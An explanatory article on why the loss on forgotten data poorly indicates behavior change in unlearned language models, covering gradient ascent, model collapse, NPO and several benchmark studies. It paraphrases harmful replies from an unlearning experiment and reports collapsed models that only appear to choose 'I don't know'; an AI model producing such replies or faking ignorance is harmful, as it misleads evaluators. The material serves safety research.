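# Why the loss on forgotten data is a poor signal of how a language model's behavior has changed

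## What the forget loss measures and how a model chooses its answer

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of particular training data, or a behavior learned from them, without training a new model from scratch. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often read it as also covering models trained on those data, though this reading is disputed. Researchers now also try to make large language models forget copyrighted books, harmful replies and knowledge useful for making weapons.

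The forget set contains the examples whose influence or content the model should lose, and the retain set contains those on which it should perform as before. For a language model, a forget set is typically a list of prompts, each paired with a recorded answer, the exact text stored in the set. The standard for true forgetting is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the literature calls such retraining the "gold standard" and that it is often too expensive for today's models, which is why researchers look for ways to adjust the existing model.

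Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created a dataset small enough to make retraining a model without the forgotten data practical. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, trained existing language models on this material, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, a second model trained without the forgotten ones shows how a model behaves when it has no information about them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that, for large language models in general, the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference.

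Developers therefore need some other sign of progress while unlearning runs. The easiest to obtain is the forget loss, because training already computes it. This loss rises as the recorded answers become less likely.

### From probabilities to a loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network outputs raw scores called logits (here 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

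Cross-entropy turns these probabilities into a measure of error. In its general form it compares two distributions, but a recorded text fixes the right next token, so the formula shrinks to

loss = −log p(recorded token).

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.9 gives 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, 0.01 gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. Each tenfold fall in probability adds 2.3 nats, whether the token drops from 0.9 to 0.09, which a user would notice, or from one in a billion to one in ten billion, which a user could never notice.

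The formula also has no term for any token other than the recorded one. If "all" is the recorded word, its loss is 0.82 nats whether the remaining 0.56 of probability is spread over thousands of words or belongs to one other word. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calls this property "local", meaning that the score depends only on the probability of what occurred. Locality is convenient for training because it lets the loss of a long text split into one term per token. But it makes the loss less useful for judging behavior, because what a model writes depends as much on the probabilities of the other tokens as on that of the recorded one.

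### Scoring a recorded answer

An answer usually runs to many tokens, and the loss scores each one separately. At each position, the model receives the prompt and the recorded tokens so far, and the loss uses the probability the model gives to the next recorded token. Even if the model gives a different token a higher probability, the next step continues from the recorded text. Engineers call this teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a guessing game that Claude Shannon devised, in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and, after a miss, hears the right answer before going on. A player who had no idea of the first word may still find the second one easy after hearing the first. The method is fast because, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, a single pass through the network scores every token of the answer at once.

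During generation, the model adds each token it produces to the context for the next one, without any such corrections. An early departure from the recorded text therefore changes the context for every later token.

The clearest measurement of how much this matters comes from a neighboring field, model editing, where researchers rewrite single facts in a model instead of erasing them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited the right answers to 3,000 questions into Llama-3-8b. They then measured the share of answer tokens that were correct, first with the recorded prefix supplied and then with the model continuing from its own tokens. The recorded prefix raised the share more when the edit was weaker. For an editing method called WISE, the share fell from 0.908 to 0.765 without the recorded prefix. When the prompt also contained task instructions, as real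 prompts often do, it fell from 0.838 to 0.592. A plain fine-tuning method lost nothing on the bare question and fell from 0.937 to 0.800 with the instructions.

In those runs, Yang and colleagues still cut each output off at the length of the recorded answer. When they let the models stop on their own and had another language model judge the results, the fine-tuning method's score on the bare question fell from 1.000 to 0.202, because the edited models gave the right answer but then kept writing repetitive, irrelevant or incorrect text. Their better-known result, success rates of 38.5% where earlier work had reported about 96%, combines the effects of teacher forcing and output length with changes in prompting and grading, so the whole gap should not be attributed to teacher forcing. Even so, the field has accepted the criticism of teacher forcing, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing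 via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core metric because teacher forcing tends to overestimate what a model can write unaided.

Supplying the recorded prefix makes an editing method look better than it is, because the aim of editing is to make the recorded answer appear. In unlearning, it can make the method look either better or worse than it is. Suppose the forget set asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and records the answer "Charles Darwin". Training lowers the probability of "Charles" as the first word to 0.01, but "Darwin" still has a probability of 0.99 after "Charles". The loss on the answer has risen to 4.6 nats, nearly all of it from the first word. When asked the question, the model may now begin with "The" instead and answer "The author was Charles Darwin". That sentence reveals the author, but the loss doesn't cover it because it isn't the recorded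 answer. Maini and colleagues note that, in their own benchmark, training on one phrasing of an answer may raise the probability of that phrasing relative to other ways of saying the same thing, so the recorded wording may be unrepresentative even before unlearning begins.

The opposite error is also easy to construct. Suppose the first token of a 20-token recorded answer has fallen to a probability of 0.01, while each of the other 19 keeps 0.99, given the recorded text before it. The model would almost never open that way, yet 19 of the 20 terms in the loss remain close to zero. How serious the change looks depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. Probabilities along a sequence multiply, so their logarithms add, and the summed loss of 4.8 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.8% for the whole answer. The averaged loss is 0.24 nats per token, the same as if every token had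 a probability of 0.79, which makes it seem that the model still has the answer nearly memorized.

Averaging the loss over tokens and summing it over the sequence are both common. Jurafsky and Martin average, while the training formula in Aboulalaâ's account sums. Maini and colleagues raise the probability of the answer to the power of one over its length, which is another form of the averaged loss. A reported loss is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used. A loss of 40 nats summed over 20 tokens is 2 nats per token, or a typical token probability of 0.135, whereas 40 nats per token is a typical token probability of about 4 in a billion billion.

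### Greedy decoding and sampling

As Aboulalaâ stresses, the model supplies only a probability distribution over tokens, not a "best" word. A separate step, with its own rules, picks a token from that distribution.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same string. After "So long and thanks for", it writes "all" every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "all" follows 44% of the time and "the" 33%. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The difference between the two methods grows with the length of the text. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at each of seven steps, greedy decoding writes that exact sequence on every run, while sampling writes it about once in 270 runs.

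Greedy decoding and sampling can lead to quite different conclusions about forgetting from the same probabilities. If the recorded token has probability 0.40 and a rival has 0.45, greedy decoding never produces the recorded token, while sampling produces it 40% of the time. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the loss on the recorded token only from 0.92 to 0.80 nats, but greedy decoding then always produces it. If the recorded token has probability 0.01 and any other token is more likely, a greedy test will never detect it, but a service that samples will still produce it in about ten of every thousand answers.

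Deployed systems usually adjust the distribution before sampling from it. One common setting, temperature, divides the logits by a constant. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. Another setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "that" can never appear. Developers normally compute the loss on the unmodified probabilities, so neither setting affects it.

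Maini et al. and Yang et al. both generate their test answers with greedy decoding, which makes the results reproducible. But Jurafsky and Martin remark that practitioners generally avoid greedy decoding with large language models because it produces generic, repetitive text, so a published leakage figure may reflect a decoding rule that few users encounter.

### Three aims under one name

The developer's goal determines whether a change in output counts as success, and people who discuss unlearning have at least three goals.

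One goal of unlearning is to hide that a record was in the training data. An outsider who can query a model may try to infer from its probabilities whether it trained on a certain text, which is called membership inference. To prevent this, the unlearned model should resemble one that never saw the record. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict form of this requirement, which is that the unlearning procedure should yield a distribution of models within a stated tolerance of the distribution that retraining on the retain set would produce. The benchmark MUSE checks part of this by running membership inference attacks on the unlearned and retrained models and comparing the results. By this standard, an unusually high forget loss is as bad as an unusually low one, because both make the record stand out.

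Another aim is to stop an unwanted kind of answer. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) collected harmful prompts with harmful replies and tried to make the model's output differ from those replies as much as possible. They accepted nonsense strings as output and said they were not trying to match a retrained model. Their examples did not have to come from the training data. The examples represented a class, such as harmful content, and the effect had to extend to harmful prompts outside the collected set.

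Others want to remove knowledge. The WMDP benchmark, for instance, measures whether a model answers fewer questions correctly in areas of biology, chemistry and computer security relevant to weapons and attacks. The recorded wording matters little here, because a model can reveal the same fact in a paraphrase or in another language. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods intended to eliminate the knowledge from those that allow it to remain in the model and restrict only the output.

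These aims can conflict. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, because such models generalize beyond their training data. In that case, removing the records perfectly would not stop the unwanted output. Conversely, a model trained to refuse every question about a forgotten author stops giving answers, but someone may still be able to extract the facts, and a model never trained on data about the author would not behave that way. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for equivalence with retraining and use other names for the other aims. They have a good case, since a score that suits one aim can be meaningless for another, but most of the experimental literature uses the word for all of them.

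Unlearning also tends to rely on the loss. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, raises the forget loss directly. Yao and colleagues warned in 2023 that the loss on forgotten samples gives "limited indications of unlearning effectiveness". A rise in this loss shows that the model assigns a lower probability to one exact text when it predicts each token from the text's own preceding tokens. It leaves open what text the model will now generate.

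## The evidence that the loss can soar while harmful answers continue

The warning by Yao and colleagues about the forget loss comes from an experiment with OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. The model had no training in refusing requests, and before unlearning it gave harmful replies to about half of the harmful prompts in their tests. For the forget set, they took questions and unsafe replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection in which each reply carries a safe or unsafe label. They then ran gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the usual training update:

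new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × gradient of the forget loss.

Ordinary training subtracts the last term, which makes the recorded text more likely. Adding it makes the text less likely.

Yao and colleagues had reason to expect this to work. In their example, a model without safety training is asked how to hurt people and may assign a high probability to "Gun", "Poison" or "Fire" as the next word. They argued that directly lowering the probability of such words is "almost guaranteed" to prevent harmful answers.

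After about 200 batches, the forget loss had passed 60, and the model was still giving harmful replies, three of which the paper prints. Asked whether thin or fat people look better, the model rambled crudely about body shapes and jeans. Asked for insults about smelly hair, it gave a vulgar one that included a slur. It told someone who asked how to become a prostitute, "You should be a prostitute". After about 1,000 batches, the model answered all three prompts with only whitespace.

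Most of the rise in the loss came in the first 200 batches, but the replies changed mainly during the next 800. The plot covers 1,200 steps on an axis that ends at about 70, so the loss can have risen by only about ten more between the crude replies and the whitespace.

Because of this, Yao and colleagues recommend continuing to train for three to five times as many batches once the forget loss has reached an abnormally high level. Their rule treats the jump in the loss as a sign that unlearning is under way, but it doesn't show how to tell from the loss when to stop. The extra training can also damage the model's answers to unrelated questions. After about 1,000 batches of plain gradient ascent, the model was answering ordinary factual questions with nonsense, such as the word "Answer" over and over.

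### The contrast with classifiers

Yao and colleagues say this is a difference between language models and classifiers, which were the focus of earlier unlearning research. They write that in classifiers, the loss on forgotten samples is often a strong indicator of success. They don't test a classifier, but arithmetic supports their claim. If a classifier chooses among ten labels and its loss on the recorded label exceeds 2.3 nats, that label has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine must be more likely, and the classifier will output a different label. A language model with a high loss on a recorded answer can still produce countless other texts, many of which may be just as harmful.

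The contrast holds only if the aim is to change the output. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned classifiers with models retrained without the forget set, and found that gradient ascent often fails to match the retrained models even for classifiers. When the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on any other unseen examples. Pushing performance on the forget set below that level also harms test performance, because the two sets are statistically related. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, they showed that combining ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can produce a model further from the retrained one than the original was. A classifier's forget loss can therefore be a poor sign that the data's influence has gone,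 even when it is a good sign that a label has changed.

### How strong the evidence is

The loss curve comes from one small model, and the evidence of continuing harm is three printed replies. Yao and colleagues give no harmful rate for the model at batch 200, so readers can't tell whether it was still answering harmfully half the time or only occasionally. They also don't show how the model answered these three prompts before unlearning. Two of the three replies start by extending the question instead of answering it, which may mean that gradient ascent had already disrupted how the model begins an answer.

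The evidence for the end state is also uneven. Two of the three prompts appear again in a second table of outputs after about 1,000 batches, where the model produces fragments such as "12" and "i can't" instead of the first table's whitespace. The tables may come from different runs, or from random sampling of the same model. Yao and colleagues moved the whole observation to an appendix in the version they presented in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but they left the claim unchanged and didn't add a harmful rate for batch 200.

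The unit of the loss is also uncertain. The formula in the paper sums the loss over the tokens of an answer, but the plot's vertical axis is labeled only "Loss". In *LLM Unlearning*, the code they released with the paper, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) instead average the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the batch. According to Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the code, *LLM Unlearning*, they created the repository on 13 October 2023 and last changed it a week later, so the code dates from the same time as the paper. But the released script is an example and also trains the model on random harmless answers, whereas the plot comes from gradient ascent alone.

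If 60 is a sum over a 50-token answer, the average loss is 1.2 nats and a typical recorded token still has a probability of 0.30, so continued harmful answers would be unsurprising. If 60 is an average, a typical recorded token has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁶. The average is the more plausible reading, though neither the paper nor the code confirms it. Small language models commonly have a loss of two or three nats per token on ordinary text, so a summed loss on a 50-token answer would start at 100 or more, and 60 would not be abnormally high.

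The code also includes a setting meant to end training once the forget loss reaches 100, but it never takes effect. The program makes the loss negative to perform ascent, then checks whether this negative number is below 100, which it always is. In practice, the run ends when it reaches its step limit, which is 1,000 by default.

### Why a falling harmful rate can mean collapse

Counting harmful replies seems the natural alternative to relying on the loss. Yao and colleagues did this for three models at the end of training, using 200 prompts from the forget set and a separate moderation model to identify harmful replies. They also measured diversity, which they define as the share of unique tokens in the generated text.

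| Model | Harmful replies, before → after | Diversity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47% → 1% | 0.787 → 0.118 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% → 1.5% | 0.823 → 0.206 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 54% → 2% | 0.355 → 0.953 |

The rate of harmful answers also fell on harmful prompts outside the forget set, from 53% to 3% for OPT-1.3B. But a diversity of 0.118 means that a 50-token reply contains only about six different tokens. Yao and colleagues gave no fluency score for this model because they considered the score meaningless when more than 80% of the text repeats a single character.

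A model that answered every prompt with whitespace would have a harmful rate of 0%, because the moderation model would find no harmful content to flag. The harmful rate therefore can't distinguish a model that has stopped giving harmful answers from one that has lost the ability to write, so it needs to be paired with a measure of whether the replies still make sense.

In one baseline, Yao and colleagues did no unlearning and only trained OPT-2.7B further on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, with no harmful examples. Its harmful rate fell from 52.5% to 15%. The printed replies are disjointed fragments of fictional dialogue, so much of the drop probably occurred because the model had stopped answering questions.

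Diversity isn't a reliable companion measure either. After gradient ascent on Llama 2, most of the printed replies to harmful prompts are long strings of "texttt", a formatting command from the typesetting system LaTeX. Yet the diversity score is 0.953, far above the original model's 0.355, probably because a string without spaces counts as a single word and therefore as entirely unique. A fixed sentence can score well for a similar reason. When Yao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B to answer harmful prompts with "I can't assist it", they measured a diversity of 0.864 and a harmful rate of 1%.

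The damage in these runs was at least partly confined to harmful prompts. Unlike the run behind the loss curve, they penalized the model for departing from the original model's predictions on normal questions. OPT-1.3B still answered those questions in sentences, though often wrong ones, and a reward model, which scores the quality of replies, gave it −3.84 on average, compared with −3.60 before. Yao and colleagues could fairly count this as success, given their aim, but the model's failure to answer harmful prompts is weak evidence about whether it lost what it had learned.

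Readers of the conference version could easily miss how the model behaved. Yao and colleagues ran the outputs through a nonsense detector and replaced whatever it flagged with "I can't assist it" before printing the examples. The conference version appears to show a polite refusal where the 2023 paper shows whitespace.

### Measuring extraction instead of loss

A year before the OPT experiment, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to make models forget memorized passages in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They raised the forget loss during training but used two other measures to decide when to stop. They tested three sizes of GPT-Neo and drew their forget sets from 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each that were known to be fairly easy to extract. They typically unlearned 32 passages at once and averaged results over five random draws.

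The simpler of their measures, memorization accuracy, uses teacher forcing and looks only at the model's most probable next token:

memorization accuracy = positions where the top token is the recorded token ÷ all positions tested.

Unlike the forget loss, memorization accuracy changes only when the model's most likely token changes. If the recorded token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 but remains the highest, the accuracy stays the same.

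Extraction likelihood drops the teacher forcing and lets the model write. Jang and colleagues cut the passage at a given point, give the model everything before the cut, and have it continue by greedy decoding. They then take every run of ten consecutive tokens in the continuation and check whether the same run occurs in the true remainder of the passage:

extraction likelihood = average over all cuts of (matching ten-token runs ÷ all ten-token runs in the continuation).

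Suppose the model writes 50 tokens and only the first 20 reproduce the passage. The continuation contains 41 runs of ten tokens, and 11 of them match, so this cut scores 27%. Repeating the test at every possible cut covers attackers who know only the opening words and those who know most of the passage.

Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when its extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy are both no higher than the averages for 10,000 held-out passages that the model was not trained on. For the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, these thresholds were 5.68% and 33.27%, respectively. The threshold for memorization accuracy is well above zero because much of ordinary text is predictable, so the model gets about a third of the tokens right even in held-out passages.

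The rule has weaknesses. The threshold depends on which unseen passages supply the averages, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, and general text may be harder or easier to predict than the passages to be forgotten. Extraction likelihood looks for exact runs of tokens, so it misses paraphrases, and it considers only one greedy continuation per cut. It also doesn't detect collapse. In one of the paper's examples, the unlearned model no longer reproduces the passage but repeats "I've been working on it for a while now" until the text ends. That output gets a low extraction score, as a sensible new sentence would.

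### General text and forgotten text

Jang and colleagues trained each model until the forget set met their rule, then compared the result with the original model. Besides the two extraction measures, they tested general ability on nine benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. They also measured perplexity on other text from the Pile, the collection GPT-Neo was trained on, and reported it in an appendix. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises with the loss.

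| Measure | 125M parameters | 1.3B parameters | 2.7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction likelihood, forget set | 30.9% → 1.0% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 70.4% → 1.6% |
| Memorization accuracy, forget set | 77.4% → 27.4% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 93.4% → 31.0% |
| Nine-benchmark average | 43.4 → 39.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 52.3 → 51.9 |
| Dialogue score | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
| Perplexity on general text | 17.8 → 577.6 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

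For the two larger models, perplexity on general text rose noticeably while the benchmark averages hardly moved. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent flattens the probabilities, which raises the loss everywhere, but that the most likely token "has not changed much". This remark concerns general text, so it doesn't show that forgotten content survives a high loss. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's choices changed a great deal on the forgotten passages, where its top token matched the original text 92.2% of the time before unlearning and 30.4% afterwards.

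Even for general text, the remark is an inference from benchmark scores. On most of the nine benchmarks, a model only has to pick from a few answers, which it can do correctly even if its top token across the whole vocabulary has changed. On the dialogue tasks it has to write, and there the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score fell by about a quarter. The benchmark average was also stable despite large shifts in individual scores. In the five runs with this model, the score on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, went from 57.4 to between 50.9 and 67.5. In one run, accuracy on a set of medical questions dropped from 53.8% to 39.4%.

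Jang and colleagues also stopped some runs early, at a looser standard. Between the early and final stops, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on general text barely changed, from 15.6 to 15.8, while its memorization accuracy on the forget set fell from 62.2% to 30.4% and its dialogue score fell from 11.6 to 8.5. The smallest model's perplexity, however, multiplied by more than 30, and its benchmark and dialogue scores fell too. A very large rise in general loss can be a real sign of damage, but a modest rise doesn't reliably show what kind of damage there is or whether there is any.

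### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the OPT-1.3B experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026 that reports both the forget loss and the harmful replies. The specific claim of harmful answers at a loss above 60 therefore still rests on the 2023 work.

Later work gives better evidence of the collapse that follows. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a model entered in an unlearning competition that, when asked for a person's email address, answered with a repeated "6 6 6 6". The team suspects that repeating digits was an easy way to satisfy the training objective, since the data contained many of them. The model still answered a question from the retain set with a proper date. But on 50 common-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.88 for a baseline model. A check limited to the forget and retain sets could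 have missed that decline.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for such output. It analyzed which prompt tokens influence a model's answer and found that none do once the model has collapsed, so the model produces nonsense whatever the question. It proposes that this happens because the unlearning loss penalizes every token in the forgotten text, including common words unrelated to the target knowledge.

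The advice to train three to five times longer is hard to reconcile with the risk of collapse. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), researchers typically limit gradient ascent to a few passes through the data to avoid it. Jang and colleagues needed only about 14 updates to bring their 1.3-billion-parameter model below the threshold, because they processed all 32 passages in each update. Yao and colleagues used much smaller updates and needed about 1,000. With settings this different, a rule to train for a fixed multiple of the time it takes the loss to jump is unlikely to carry over from one experiment to another.

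Researchers still treat a high forget loss as a goal. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) explicitly maximizes it, which aims to make forgetting more effective, and takes smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set to limit instability. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) disputes this approach, arguing that gradient ascent can raise the loss without removing the representations that encode the information.

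*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses gradient ascent as a representative baseline to study what happens when the forget set omits some of what a model has memorized. For one small step, the effect on examples outside the forget set is approximately

rise in their loss ≈ learning rate × (gradient on the forget set · gradient on those examples).

The dot is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. Each step therefore raises the loss on the recorded answers, but it makes another harmful answer less likely only to the extent that the two gradients align. If they point in opposing directions, the step makes that other answer more likely.

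## Why gradient ascent can raise the loss without limit

The loss on a recorded token is −log p, which grows without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero. Yao and colleagues saw the forget loss pass 60 during gradient ascent, and nothing in the method would have kept it from passing 600. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which can't fall below zero, and *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) uses this lower bound to explain why the loss can't diverge in that direction.

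The lack of a ceiling causes trouble mainly because gradient ascent pushes harder on tokens that it has already made improbable.

### The push on an improbable token

Softmax gives the recorded token the probability p = e^z / (e^z + S), where z is the token's logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The loss is therefore log(e^z + S) − z. Differentiating with respect to z gives e^z / (e^z + S) − 1, or

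slope of the loss = p − 1.

Gradient ascent raises the loss by lowering z, and the gradient has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This magnitude is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.999 when p is 0.001. Ordinary training uses the same gradient but raises z, so its updates shrink as p approaches 1.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in terms of probabilities instead of logits. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p, and the paper attributes excessive unlearning to the factor 1/p, which becomes very large for improbable tokens. This agrees with the logit account, because a small change in z changes p at a rate of p(1 − p), and multiplying this by 1/p gives 1 − p again. The push on the logit therefore never exceeds 1, but it stays close to 1 as p approaches zero, so training keeps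 lowering the logit even when doing so hardly changes p or what the model writes.

When a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its loss rises from 0.1 to 6.9 nats. If the probability then falls to e^−60, or about 9 in 10²⁷, the loss rises by another 53 nats, to 60, even though this second drop in probability is smaller than 0.001. Almost nine-tenths of the total increase in loss therefore comes after the probability has already fallen to 0.001.

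The shape of the loss curve can mislead too. In a model whose only adjustable number is the log-odds of the recorded token, log(p / (1 − p)), the size of the gradient is also 1 − p. If p starts at 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient ascent needs about 1,030 steps to bring p down to 0.5 and about 80 more to bring it to 0.001. The loss then climbs in a nearly straight line, by 0.1 nats per step, and reaches 60 after another 530 steps. Those 530 steps would look like steady progress on the curve, although the token's probability was already only 0.001 when they began.

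### From a constant push to collapse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a wasted push is harmful because it affects more than the recorded token and moves the whole model away from where it started. They call the result "catastrophic collapse". Their example is a linear classifier, which has a separate list of weights for each label. To get a label's logit, the classifier multiplies each feature of the input by the matching weight and adds up the results.

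Suppose an input x has a recorded label that the classifier already considers nearly impossible. The gradient for that label's weights is

(1 − p) × x ≈ x.

Each step of gradient ascent subtracts the same vector, the learning rate times x, from the weights, so they keep moving in a straight line and never converge.

The classifier uses the same weights to score every other input. If another input x′ shares features with x, each step also lowers its score for that label by the learning rate times the inner product x · x′. Suppose x · x is 1, x · x′ is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 500 unnecessary steps, the score for x has fallen by another 50, which changes nothing in practice. The score for x′ has fallen by 10, which divides the odds of that label by about 22,000. If the label was the right answer for x′, the classifier now gets it wrong. A language model has tokens in place of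 labels, and forgotten answers share many tokens and contexts with everything else the model writes.

In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to networks with several layers. They prove that if gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the logits must grow without limit. This requires the final layer's weights to grow without limit if the inputs to that layer stay bounded, and if the inputs don't stay bounded, the gradients grow without limit. Wang and colleagues saw signs of something similar in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the output layer's contribution to the rising loss stayed large late in training. They suggest the layer was simply scaling up the logits, which is an easy way to raise a loss that has no upper limit.

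The usual remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time, by minimizing the retain loss minus the forget loss. But this difference can fall while the model gets worse. For example, a step that raises the forget loss by 50 nats and the retain loss by 10 lowers the difference by 40. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows models producing gibberish after such training, despite the retain term. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that extreme gradients from the ascent term can overwhelm those from the retain term.

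### Training curves on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues followed the collapse step by step as they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's fictional authors. They tracked two scores, each averaged over five runs. The first, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how the unlearned and retrained models rate right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors. They count a value above 0.05, where the test finds no significant difference between the models, as meaningful forgetting. The second, model utility, combines several measures of performance on retained authors, real authors and general facts.

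On the 1% task, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. On the larger tasks, it peaked below 0.05 and then dropped to a tiny fraction of that. Model utility quickly fell to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. Adding a retain loss didn't prevent the fall in forget quality.

Forget quality falls after the peak because the retrained model still answers questions about the forgotten authors in fluent but wrong sentences. Gradient ascent briefly brings the original model closer to this behavior, then carries it past. Since the forget loss rises both before and after the peak, it can't show where to stop. Zhang and colleagues report that the best stopping time varied from case to case without a discernible pattern.

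Wang and colleagues located the damage more precisely, again on the 5% task. They used the inner product of gradients to estimate how much each of about 60 steps helped or harmed the model's performance on other data. The harm to retained material was concentrated between steps 20 and 40.

They also compared several unlearning methods, each with an added penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. With this penalty, gradient ascent lowered Llama 2's utility from 0.63 to 0.54 on the 1% task and to zero on both larger tasks. A separate score for how strongly the model still stored the recorded answers fell from 0.77 to 0.00 on the 5% forget set, which looks like perfect forgetting, but it also fell from 0.83 to 0.03 on retained answers.

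Collapse can even look like an admission of ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) added an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Some models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods often chose it, but they could answer very few ordinary questions. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the option's position, the rate at which the models chose it dropped toward chance, because they had been picking a position in the list regardless of its text.

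### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative to gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), whose updates shrink as the recorded answer becomes less likely. They adapted it from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A forget set contains only answers to reject, so they dropped the term for the preferred answer from the formula.

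Let r be the recorded answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimizes

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As training makes the answer less likely, r approaches zero and so does the NPO loss, which can't go any lower. Without the "1 +", the formula would reduce to 2 log r. That expression has no lower limit, and minimizing it amounts to gradient ascent.

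To find how hard NPO pushes, write s for log r, so that r^β = e^(βs). The derivative of log(1 + e^(βs)) with respect to s is βe^(βs) / (1 + e^(βs)). Multiplying by 2/β removes the β in front and leaves

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

The probability before unlearning is fixed, so the gradient of s is the gradient of the answer's current log-probability, which gradient ascent also uses. NPO therefore takes the same steps multiplied by this weight. At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so the two methods begin identically. If β is very small, the weight stays close to 1 for a long time, and as β goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

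Take β = 0.1 and an answer whose log-probability has fallen by 60 nats. Then r is e^−60, r^β is e^−6 or about 0.0025, and the weight is about 0.005. Gradient ascent still has a weight of 1, so it pushes about 200 times as hard. The weight fades gradually on the way there:

| Fall in the answer's log-probability (nats) | Gradient ascent weight | NPO weight (β = 0.1) | NPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
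| 0 | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues also proved how fast each method moves a model away from its starting point. The distance grows linearly with the number of steps for gradient ascent but only logarithmically for NPO, which they describe as exponentially slower. The proof is for logistic regression with no more forget examples than features and very little overlap between the examples. For language models, the evidence that NPO is more stable comes from experiments.

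Even in the proof, NPO keeps lowering the log-odds of a forgotten label. After t steps, they have fallen by roughly (1/β) × log(1 + ct), where c is a constant. With β = 0.1, a fall of 60 requires ct to reach about 400, and a fall of 120 requires about 163,000. Doubling the fall therefore takes about 400 times as many steps, compared with about twice as many under gradient ascent. So although the NPO loss is bounded below, the forget loss can still rise without limit, but much more slowly than under gradient ascent.

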